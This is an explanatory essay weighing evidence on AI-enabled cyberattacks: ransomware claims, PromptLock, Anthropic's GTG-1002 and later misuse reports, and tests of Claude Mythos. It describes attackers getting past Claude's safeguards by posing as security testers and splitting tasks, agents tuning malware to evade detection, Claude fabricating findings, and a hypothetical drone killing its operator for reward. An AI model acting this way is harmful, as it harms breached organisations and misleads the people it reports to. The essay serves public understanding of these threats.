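Some of the examples have little to do with AI as most readers would understand it. Siegel and colleagues call WannaCry and NotPetya, two pieces of malware from 2017, examples of "AI-powered self-propagating attacks". Both spread automatically, but by following fixed instructions. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025), a paper from New York University, more accurately describes WannaCry as ransomware combined with exploits that let it spread. Siegel and colleagues also list EyeSpy among recent malware, though the title of their source includes "proof-of-concept".

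Two of the four authors worked for Safe Security, which sells software for managing cyber risk, and one of them, Vidit Baxi, had co-founded it. The cover page discloses their employer. But the paper also recommends using AI to calculate a company's cyber risk, citing a Safe Security blog post on how the firm was "transforming" that field. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan, the research group that published the paper, also has reasons to attract attention, because it is a consortium that recruits members from industry.

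The university's name helped the figure spread. Cybersecurity at MIT Sloan announced in its *Newsletter #59* (2025) that researchers had been "able to determine" it. By September the trade press had picked it up. Sivesind assured readers in *When Ransomware Meets AI* (2025) that the statistic "isn't theoretical". Red Sky Alliance's *AI & Ransomware Together* repeated Sivesind's article almost word for word, including that assurance. Rosenquist (2025), a security blogger, wrote that criminals' adoption of AI had "outpaced predictions".

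Headline writers went further. Mugglehead's *Eight out of 10 latest ransomware attacks are AI-powered, MIT says* credited MIT alone and applied the figure to all recent attacks worldwide. TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* inverted the figure, which implied that someone had examined the remaining attacks and found no AI in them.

Security researchers noticed the paper in the autumn. Kevin Beaumont, who tracks ransomware gangs, called it "absolutely ridiculous" and wrote that it described almost every major gang as using AI "without any evidence", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025). Marcus Hutchins, who stopped WannaCry in 2017, wrote that he burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the methodology. Techzine, a technology news site, reported that critics also objected to the paper's use of malware that had been inactive for years. Both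 sites noted that Google's AI search summary also contradicted the figure, but an AI summary is poor evidence that the figure is wrong.

Beaumont added that the claim about the gangs was false, which probably went too far. After BlackBasta's internal chats leaked in February 2025, researchers at the security company Trellix found that members had used ChatGPT for tasks such as writing letters and debugging code. By 2024 many criminals were probably using chatbots for something. His stronger objection was that the authors had no evidence that AI drove the attacks.

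MIT Sloan took the paper down around the end of October, more than six months after its date, and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews". Siegel said the main points were that the use of AI in ransomware was increasing, that someone should find a way to measure it, and that companies could prepare. All three are reasonable, but if the field still needs a way to measure AI use, the paper's title should not have included a measurement.

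Three articles that carried the claim were not fully corrected. MIT Sloan gave its own article, by Church, a milder title, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, and added an editor's note saying the article no longer mentioned a paper "that is being updated". The note was still there in May 2026, but it does not say that the figure was unsupported. TechRadar's original story had no correction in March 2026, although the same journalist had written its story about the withdrawal. Sivesind's article had no correction in July.

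Criminals have since made more use of AI. In July 2026 the OECD's incident monitor recorded *JADEPUFFER* (2026), an extortion campaign in which an AI agent reportedly stole passwords and destroyed databases without human help. In November the security company Bitdefender described an attack on European schools carried out partly by a person and partly by an AI agent. Baciu writes in *3AM Hits European Schools* that it was the first case of this kind the company had investigated, but Siegel and colleagues had written 19 months earlier that AI was already "automating entire attack sequences". THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) summarizes research from August that found AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the old methods.

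### PromptLock and the drone that killed nobody

In August 2025, researchers at the security company ESET found an unfamiliar program on VirusTotal, a website where people upload suspicious files for scanning. The program sent prewritten prompts to an OpenAI model that anyone can download, and the model wrote scripts to search, copy and encrypt a victim's files. ESET (2025) named it PromptLock and announced it on August 26 as the first known AI-powered ransomware. The company added that nobody had seen it in an actual attack and that it was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. In a press release the next day, ESET (2025) repeated the caveat but called the threat "very real".

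That day Witts (2025), in *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers*, reported that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", which in security means in real use. TechRadar promised in the headline of *The first AI-powered ransomware has been spotted* to explain why everyone should be worried, though the article did call PromptLock a proof of concept. Infosecurity Magazine and Thailand's national cybersecurity agency, in ThaiCERT's *PromptLock* (2025), kept the caveat, so the claim could spread without being exaggerated.

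Researchers at New York University built PromptLock and uploaded the prototype to VirusTotal themselves, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. The university says ESET learned this two days after announcing its discovery, and ESET updated its post on September 3, eight days after the announcement. ESET maintained that its findings "remain valid". That is true in the narrow sense that the program was ransomware and used AI, but many readers would take "first known case" to mean that criminals had used it.

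The main error, reporting a demonstration as an event, came after ESET's announcement. ESET made the error easier to make by putting the discovery in the headline and the caveat further down. NYU also benefited from the mix-up, which it publicized in NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*. It had better grounds for publicity in November 2025, when Google reported finding malware in real use that called on language models (NYU Tandon, *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*).

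The drone story contained a mistake from the start. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in London. He described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites but needed a human operator's permission to strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator when the operator refused permission. After trainers taught it not to do that, it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using.

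The society included the talk in its online write-up of the summit, and the story began to spread widely around June 1. DroneXL (2023) attributed the story to "official statements". Task & Purpose's *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* attributed one officer's talk to the whole Air Force.

On June 2 the society added a notice that Hamilton had misspoken and was describing a "thought experiment" from outside the military. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes him as saying, "We've never run that experiment." The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. The correction came about ten days after the talk and about a day after the story spread widely. The War Zone, a military news site, added the correction to its article, but on June 5 PolitiFact was still checking Instagram posts that presented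 the simulation as real.

Hamilton also said that nobody needed to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. That was reasonable, because AI systems do sometimes score points in ways their designers never intended. But a thought experiment shows only what might go wrong with a badly designed scoring system. The story was much more alarming as people first read it because a real Air Force simulation would have shown that a particular system actually behaved this way.

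### What incident databases count

Incident databases are supposed to replace anecdotes with numbers. The best known are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit, and a monitor run by the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. Both rely heavily on news stories, so errors in the news can end up in their data.

The OECD monitor uses AI to summarize and label its entries. It calls an event an "incident" if harm has occurred and a "hazard" if harm could plausibly follow. The monitor's entry on PromptLock, *NYU Researchers Develop AI-Powered Ransomware Prototype* (2025), is correctly labeled a hazard. But the entry groups five news articles, and the monitor's AI labeled two of them incidents. One of the two, from September 6, announced the "first ever AI powered ransomware", three days after ESET's update. The AI's explanation for the label was that PromptLock "directly causes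 harm", though it had never harmed anyone.

Other entries have the wrong label. *AI-Generated In-Browser Ransomware Technique Emerges via DeepSeek* (2026) describes researchers' finding that a Chinese model had produced a new way to encrypt files through a web browser. The software labeled this an incident because the code "can cause harm", which is the definition of a hazard. Another entry, *AI Chatbots Used by Terrorist Groups to Plan Attacks and Manufacture Weapons*, presents a set of studies as a single incident with deaths.

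The entries also vary widely in scope. *AI-Driven Cyber Attacks Surge Globally, Increasing Harm to Organizations* (2026) covers a year of attacks around the world and attributes a 70 percent rise since 2023 to AI and automation. The underlying statistics show an average of 1,968 attacks a week per organization. *AI-Driven Ransomware Attacks Surge in Taiwan, Causing Widespread Harm* (2026) covers a trend in one country. Each is a single entry, as is PromptLock. An attack on a Taiwanese company could have its own entry and also be part of the national one. If two newspapers use different names for the same malware, the software that creates the entries could enter it twice.

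The OECD warns on each page that the information does not represent its official views, but that warning is easily lost when someone cites "OECD data".

The AI Incident Database relies more on human editors, who review submissions and group reports of the same event under one number, so an event covered in fifty articles should count once. But the editors can include only what somebody has reported, and their entries range from a chatbot's bad advice to a fatal crash. Stanford University's AI Index counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56 percent more than for 2023. Readers can't tell from the count alone whether AI became more harmful that year, because many more people were also using it and more journalists were writing about it.

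Despite these problems, the databases may still undercount incidents, because victims often keep attacks quiet to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. When the FBI secretly got into the network of the Hive ransomware gang in 2022, it found that only about 20 percent of the gang's victims had reported anything to law enforcement. Even victims who come forward may not know that the attacker used AI.

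AI companies can see some misuse that victims cannot, but they largely choose what to publish. The public knows about the Chinese espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025 because Anthropic decided to announce it. If attackers run a model on their own computers, as PromptLock was designed to allow, no AI company has a record of their requests. A database can therefore contain several entries about a prototype that harmed nobody and none about a company that quietly paid a ransom. Nobody knows the size of the overcount or the undercount, so there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

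## What reported AI cyberattacks show

AI companies can see misuse that victims cannot, so they have become the main source of evidence on how attackers use AI. Outsiders have few ways to check what these companies publish. Their most disputed report is about an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, carried out by a group it calls GTG-1002.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company noticed the activity in mid-September and spent the next ten days tracing it and banning accounts. Anthropic blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirmed only "a handful of successful intrusions", and press reports put the number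 at up to four. Readers could easily mistake the number of organizations targeted for the number breached. CyberScoop, in the first sentence of its otherwise careful article *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, wrote that the hackers had breached at least 30 organizations.

The hackers had written a program that split each attack into small technical jobs and passed them to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. They told Claude that they worked for security firms testing clients' defenses, and each job looked harmless by itself. Claude did the jobs mostly with ordinary security-testing software that anyone can download. An attack went roughly like this:

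1. A person entered a target. Claude surveyed its systems and looked for weaknesses.
2. A person read Claude's findings and decided whether to break in. If the answer was yes, Claude broke in.
3. Claude collected passwords and other credentials inside the network. A person reviewed them and decided whether Claude could use them on the most sensitive systems.
4. Claude searched databases and sorted what it found by its value as intelligence. A person decided what to keep.
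5. Claude wrote notes on the whole operation, so that someone else could take over.

Anthropic estimated that people had to step in at perhaps four to six critical points per campaign, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025).

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the attack's "tactical work" independently, but most news stories said that AI had carried out 80 to 90 percent of the attack. Anthropic inferred its figure from the speed, number and pattern of the requests. It did not explain what counted as a unit of work, and the percentage depends heavily on that. In one example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Measured by time, Claude did between 86 and 99 percent of that job. But a person's decision to break into a government agency may matter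 more than hours of scanning, even if it takes only a few minutes.

The percentage also seems to leave out the preparation. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that building the program that directed Claude was the hardest part of the system, and that people had done it. If, for example, people spent 200 hours building the program and then 15 hours on a campaign in which Claude did 85 hours of work, counting the preparation would lower Claude's share from 85 percent to 28 percent. But the hackers could reuse the program on later targets, and Claude's share would rise with each one.

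Claude also often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and it presented public information as an important discovery. The hackers had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic drew some conclusions that a single case can't support. It wrote that the campaign probably reflected how other companies' leading models behaved, although it could see only its own. It also wrote that less experienced groups could now potentially carry out attacks like this, but it described the group it had caught as well resourced and professionally coordinated. Its announcement first gave the peak rate as thousands of requests per second, which it soon corrected to thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic ended the report with promotional framing, calling Claude's abilities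 "crucial for cyber defense".

### What the critics said

Many security researchers complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. Companies that report an intrusion normally publish indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let others find out whether they were hit. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticized the MIT Sloan paper on ransomware, pointed out that Anthropic had published none. The Stack, a technology news site, noted that Anthropic had not named any of the hackers' tools either. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that defenders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up or how often people had to intervene.

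Other critics doubted that AI had added much. Beaumont called the techniques "off-the-shelf things" that existing defenses could detect. Only a few of the attacks had worked. Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, did not believe that attackers could get the models "to jump through hoops that nobody else can", according to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*.

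The attribution to China looked odd to some. Tiffany Saade, a researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use an American model, whose owner could watch them, instead of building something in private. She suggested that they might have wanted the US government to notice. China's foreign ministry said that China does not support hacking.

Some critics also said the report served the company's interests. The security researcher Daniel Card called it a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. After US senator Chris Murphy reacted to the report with alarm, Yann LeCun told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". The Stack recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had boasted that a Claude model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code. A researcher examined the example and found that the model had apparently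 invented both the flaw and the fix.

### What Anthropic answered

Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had privately shared indicators of compromise with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with. That may have protected those organizations, but everyone else still had only Anthropic's word. To link the hackers to China, he cited overlaps with the servers and behavior of earlier Chinese state hackers, and a list of targets that matched the interests of China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. Working hours are weak evidence, since several other countries share China's time zone and anyone can imitate a schedule. The overlaps would be much stronger evidence, but Klein said he could not reveal everything Anthropic had.

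Anthropic argued that having an AI direct the tools was new, and it had never denied that the tools themselves were ordinary. Klein thought the same work would otherwise have taken about ten people. His guess is the closest thing in the case to a measure of how much the AI helped the hackers, and nobody outside Anthropic can test it. Tentler's objection was weaker than it looked, because the hackers had disguised what they were doing and the New York University researchers behind PromptLock had already used a language model to automate much of a ransomware attack in a laboratory.

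The low success rate, four out of 30, is hard to interpret because nobody knows how many of the same organizations a team of human hackers would have got into. A spy agency might also be satisfied with getting into one government ministry.

LeCun's charge deserves less weight because Meta has a stake in open models. The case was also a poor example for a company that wanted to frighten people about open models, since the hackers had fooled a closed one.

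As of early December 2026, no victim, government or other company appears to have publicly confirmed the campaign. The only new details come from Anthropic, which wrote in June that the hackers had compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. In September it attributed the campaign to a "suspected" state-sponsored group, a more cautious description than it used in 2025, and did not explain the change.

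### Reports from other companies

Other companies were publishing reports on hackers' use of AI at the time, and some were easier to check. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI described groups linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea using ChatGPT for research, translation and simple programming, but found no significant attacks that depended on it. In October 2025 the security company Volexity reported that a group it believed to be linked to China was almost certainly using language models. Volexity published indicators of compromise, but its evidence for the use of AI was indirect, and included the pace of the campaign and "nonsensical decisions" that a person would have been unlikely to make. That month OpenAI banned accounts that overlapped with the same group. The two companies had separate sources of evidence, since Volexity was watching the victims and OpenAI was watching its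 own models. The GTG-1002 report lacks this kind of corroboration. According to The Stack, OpenAI described some of the programs that attackers had made with its models as having "low-to-mid maturity".

A few weeks later, Google described malware that queries a language model while it runs. According to a summary by ICAEW, an accountants' institute, Google concluded that the existing tools were not very successful and were only in testing. But at least one of the programs had already been used in attacks on Ukrainian officials. Ukraine's government response team reported it in July 2025 and tentatively blamed the attacks on Russian military intelligence.

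These reports are strong evidence that hackers were using AI in 2025. GTG-1002 looks unusual by comparison, because Anthropic described AI carrying out an attack, while nearly everyone else described AI helping hackers.

### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's own data support that impression, since most of the hackers it banned used Claude to prepare attacks and only a few used it to carry them out. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each account's activity to a public catalog of attack techniques and recorded 13,873 observations. About two thirds of the accounts had used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5 percent, had used it for lateral movement, which means spreading from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

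Anthropic emphasized a rise in risk. Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first half of the year to 56 percent in the second. They took this as a sign that more hackers were using AI and that AI was helping them do more.

The data can't show the first of these. The 832 accounts were a subset of those Anthropic had banned, chosen because it had enough detail about them. Suppose 300 serious hackers used Claude in each half of the year, and Anthropic had enough detail on 100 of them in the first half and 250 in the second. If it also had enough detail on 200 minor hackers in each half, the serious share would rise from 33 to 56 percent even if hackers' behavior hadn't changed. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also found that hackers' requests shifted somewhat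 toward work inside networks, which better detection alone would not obviously cause.

The score adds together how threatening the hacker seems, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted, so it doesn't measure uplift either. A person who builds working malware and never uses it can still score well above zero. That is sensible for a company deciding whom to investigate first, but a higher average score doesn't necessarily mean that more attacks succeeded. GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although dozens of medium-risk accounts each used about as many techniques. Guru and colleagues attribute the high score to the way the group had Claude link the techniques together. Anthropic designed the scale and supplied the facts, so the score adds nothing to the evidence for the case.

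### The September 2026 report

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. (It also deals with propaganda, fraud and further accusations of model copying.) Its main cyber cases are more serious than anything the company had described before:

| Group | Who it was, according to Anthropic | Targets | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Spies linked to the Russian state | More than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and Europe | Took email from at least eight organizations and 300,000 identity records from a North African agency |
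| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters | Companies in many industries | Took data on about 200 customers of one software provider |
| GTG-10007 | Chinese-speaking hackers, two of them undergraduates | About 50 organizations | Took student data from one company and citizens' records from a Southeast Asian agency |
| GTG-50020 | A Russian-speaking criminal | Travel and financial platforms, then about 30 AI companies | Stole an AI vendor's access keys but failed to reach an unreleased Claude model |
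| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking activist | 42 organizations, including political parties and media outlets | Got into at least 14 |

This time Anthropic published much more that others could check. It listed server addresses and web domains, named pieces of malware, and gave the online aliases of several hackers. Microsoft had already described, in July 2026, a method the Russian group used to reach hotel guests through the WiFi, so Anthropic is not the only source for that part of the case. However, most victims remain unnamed, and a server address can show that an attack happened but not how much of it Claude did.

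AI also acted with more autonomy in these cases. In one ShinyHunters operation, the hackers took sign-in tokens for more than 40 organizations in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. The Russian group had agents that tested its malware against security products and modified it until the products no longer detected it. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic added that several of the most serious break-ins came from operations that a person directed at every step, and that no operation relied on an entirely new technique.

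Anthropic's boldest claim was that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers", and CyberScoop repeated it in the headline *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Most of the cases are poor evidence for it. Anthropic connected the Russian group to Midnight Blizzard, which Western governments blame for the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020, well before ChatGPT was released. ShinyHunters had been stealing data for years. One of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company. The French-speaking activist is a better example, because one person got into 14 organizations and built a search engine for the stolen data, but nobody knows how skilled that person already was. Anthropic defined uplift as the extra harm that AI causes, but it had no comparison group of similar hackers working without AI.

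The cases can't establish a trend either, because Anthropic chose them as the most notable and novel it had seen. But they show that by the summer of 2026, several unconnected groups were running the kind of operation that had looked exceptional the year before. None of these hackers used Anthropic's strongest models.

### What criminals say to each other

Criminals talking among themselves have less reason than companies to impress the public. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million underground forum posts for AI-related terms. They found 97,895 discussions started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and December 10, 2025. Software sorted the discussions by topic, and two researchers read and coded about 3,200 of them. One of the researchers read more than 20,000 others.

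Hughes and colleagues found a great deal of interest in AI but little disruption from it. Novice hackers got hardly anything useful out of chatbots and mostly went on using ready-made programs. People who could already code saved some time. Forum members constantly asked for free access to "dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, but almost nobody described succeeding with them. The developers of one such product complained about the media attention and admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". AI had made more difference to spam websites, fake social media accounts and romance scams, which were already highly automated. They also found that the chatbot companies' safeguards helped, since by late 2024 methods of getting around them usually stopped working within days.

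Hughes and colleagues later added discussions up to July 10, 2026, and read another 575. In January forum members had started to adopt Claude on a large scale, much as ordinary programmers had, but they used it mostly for routine coding. The researchers concluded that up to mid-2026 there was no evidence that AI had caused "major structural disruption" on the hacking side of cybercrime. But they moderated the tone of their summary, which in an earlier peer-reviewed version had ended by suggesting that even complaints about the rise of AI-assisted criminals might be overstated. The revised summary describes existing kinds of crime growing in scale.

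The forums are open to anyone, so the study provides little evidence about spies or closed criminal groups. People who have found something profitable may also not announce it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if the tools worked well, somebody would be selling them or offering lessons. That is a good argument about the forums, but it would hardly apply to Russian intelligence. The security company Sophos also looked at underground forums and found people selling access to AI models to buyers who had to ask each other for basic instructions. Sophos sells protection against hackers, so it had no obvious reason to make them look incompetent.

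### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

On November 3, 2026, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in cyber incidents. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) noted that experts could see many more software flaws coming to light but no matching increase in attacks that used them. Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency may have needed time to recognize a rise that was already happening.

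The attackers used what the NCSC calls agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model direct a set of hacking tools, much as GTG-1002's did. Security testers originally built them to find weaknesses in their clients' systems, but anyone can now download one and connect it to a cheap open model or to illegally resold access to a better one. The best known, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on the NCSC's account, that some of the attacks in Britain interrupted services and others gave the attackers a foothold inside networks.

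The NCSC acknowledged that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools a typical hacker could already get, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy, so defenders can easily detect them for now. But agents work faster than people, search more thoroughly, and cost little to run. Suppose a team of people attacks 20 organizations a month and gets into 2. Agents with a tenth of that success rate would get into 20 if they attacked 2,000 organizations in the same time.

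In an earlier forecast, the NCSC had judged it almost certain that by 2027 AI would increase the volume of attacks on systems whose owners had not installed security updates. The agency has its own interest in being believed, but it sells no AI model, and it made its prediction before it could know the result. The main gap in its evidence is that the news accounts do not include any count of the attacks.

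Japan has figures on data breaches but much less evidence about AI's role in them. Businesses there reported 830 cases of unauthorized access to personal information in the first half of October 2026, or about 52 a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). They reported 303 cases in all of September, or about 10 a day, and 1,256 in the whole fiscal year 2025. The 260 million people in the headline are twice Japan's population because the figure counts many people more than once.

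Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) describes many of the attacks as powered by AI, but Xinhua's article on the same surge does not mention AI. The surge may also have other causes. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) reports a survey showing a sharp increase in breaches through outside services, such as companies that send out email for others. If hackers break into one such company and 100 of its customers each report a breach, one attack can be counted as 100 cases. The timing fits the British account well, and AI probably contributed to the surge, but the figures don't show how much.

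The forum study's data end two months before the rise that the NCSC described, so the study can no longer support the view that AI has made little difference to hacking. Its explanation of why novices struggled may still be right for the period it covers. But a novice who downloads a finished framework needs less skill than one who asks a chatbot to write malware, so that finding also needs to be rechecked.

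### Which of the 2025 objections held up

The critics were right that Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 could not be verified, and it still can't be. Later attacks of the same kind make the account more believable, but they do not confirm that this group attacked those targets or worked for China. The events of autumn 2026 also do not show that AI drove 80 percent of ransomware attacks in 2024, as the MIT Sloan paper claimed. The critics were also right that GTG-1002's techniques were ordinary, and the NCSC was still finding the same thing a year later.

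They were wrong to conclude that ordinary techniques made the AI unimportant. Card had complained that most organizations could not manage decent passwords or prompt updates, and that attackers were still beating them with simple scripts. He meant that they had bigger problems than AI. But weaker defenses let a cheap automated attacker do more with well-known methods. Tentler's doubt that attackers could get so much out of the models has held up worst, since both criminals and spies were doing so by late 2026.

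The charge of marketing is harder to settle. Anthropic did use the case to recommend its own product, and it had little evidence for its conclusions about less skilled attackers. But a government agency that doesn't sell AI models has since described the same method as widely used, so the danger was real even if Anthropic benefited from warning about it.

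## Testing the claim that Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release

Anthropic's claims about Claude Mythos Preview were easier to check than its account of GTG-1002, because outsiders could test the model once they had access, and software maintainers can tell whether a flaw reported in their code is real.

"Too dangerous to release" combines several claims that need different evidence. Mythos could have been good at hacking without being much better at it than other models. Even if it was much better, Anthropic could have been wrong to hold it back.

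### What Anthropic announced and withheld

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three cases that maintainers had already fixed. A flaw in the operating system OpenBSD had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. A 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Mythos had also combined several flaws in Linux to give an ordinary user complete control of the machine.

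The announcement did not contain the phrase "too dangerous to release". Anthropic said it needed better safeguards before it could offer models like Mythos to everyone.

Anthropic also withheld the details of most of the flaws. Security researchers normally give maintainers 90 days to fix a flaw before describing it in public, because attackers read the descriptions too. Anthropic instead published hashes, which are short codes computed from each report. Changing a single letter of a report would change its hash, so when Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can use the hash to confirm that the text hasn't been rewritten, though not that the flaw is real.

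Eleven organizations joined Project Glasswing at the start, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. About 40 others that build or maintain important software also had access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

The program also helped Anthropic commercially. Amazon Web Services advertised the restricted model to its customers the same day in *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026). Once the free credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $125 per million output tokens. By then, some of the world's largest software buyers would have built Mythos into their security work.

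### The first objections

Heidy Khlaaf complained that Anthropic had not given a false-positive rate or a comparison with existing automated tools, according to the AI Now Institute's *Safety first puts Anthropic ahead in game of AI spin*. She also said that keeping the model private made it harder for experts to validate the claims. False positives matter because someone has to check every alarm. If a tool raises 10,000 alarms and 2,000 are real, its maker can truthfully say that it found thousands of flaws, but people have to discard four false alarms for each real one.

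The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, called the published examples "a highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that contractors reviewed 198 findings and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 percent of them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that the claim of thousands of vulnerabilities rested on those 198 reviews. A random sample of 198 would be large enough, since the agreement rate for all the findings would very likely be within five points of 89 percent. But if Anthropic picked the most promising findings for review, the rate for the rest could be much lower.

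Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed out that Anthropic had credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 such flaws. On one standard test, Mythos scored 83.1 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6 percent, so Mythos failed about half as often.

Nine days after the announcement, CSO Online's *Behind the Mythos hype, Glasswing has just one confirmed CVE* (2026) reported the security company VulnCheck's count of CVEs, which are entries in the public catalog of known software flaws. By November, VulnCheck had counted 442 CVEs that it could credit to Anthropic, so the low April count mostly reflected how long it takes to fix and publish a flaw.

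Many people compared the announcement with that of GPT-2. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* argued that this time there was real evidence to examine. OpenAI had warned in 2019 about what people might do with its model, whereas Anthropic claimed to have already found specific flaws in specific programs, which others could eventually check.

### The British government's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported results from two kinds of test in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

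One test was a set of security puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The testers hide a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and the model has to find the weakness and use it to get the flag. Mythos succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests only a few skills, while a real attack can take dozens of steps on many machines.

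For that reason AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6.

A later version of Mythos completed all 32 steps in 6 of 10 attempts, as AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic's partners received this version, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*. A small gain in reliability at each step can double the number of complete attacks. A model that got each step right 96 percent of the time would complete all 32 about 27 percent of the time, and at 98.4 percent it would do so about 60 percent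 of the time. However, two equally good models given ten attempts each would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the improvement could also be due to chance.

The later version also completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had failed only because it got stuck in the part of the network with ordinary computers.

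AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it was inside. In the tests, it had been given network access and told to attack. AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks, because the test networks had no active defenders and lacked much of the security software that companies use, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

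The consulting firm Booz Allen tested models on a defended network, and only Mythos got from first access to full control. But The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that the firm had given the models no supporting software, and that adding a cheap program removed Mythos's advantage. Real attackers use such programs, so the test is weak evidence that Mythos would help them much more than another model would.

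The best evidence of a large improvement concerns exploits, programs that use a software flaw to break into a system. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd gave models 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and asked for working exploits. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos took full control in 21 cases. Only one other model took full control in any, and it did so in 2, with the help of proprietary software. Cheng and colleagues work for Anthropic, which ran its own models on the test, but the Carnegie Mellon researchers checked the results. Together with AISI's findings, these results show that Mythos was a powerful hacking tool, at least in tests.

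### How many flaws were real and how many got fixed

In May, Anthropic said its partners had used Mythos to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Outsiders can't check most of these, but a few partners gave figures. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. Those fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real, because Mozilla had little reason to repair working code.

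More information is available about open-source software, which anyone can inspect. A public dashboard from Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for November 2, covering Mythos and other Claude models:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates that the models found | 37,966 |
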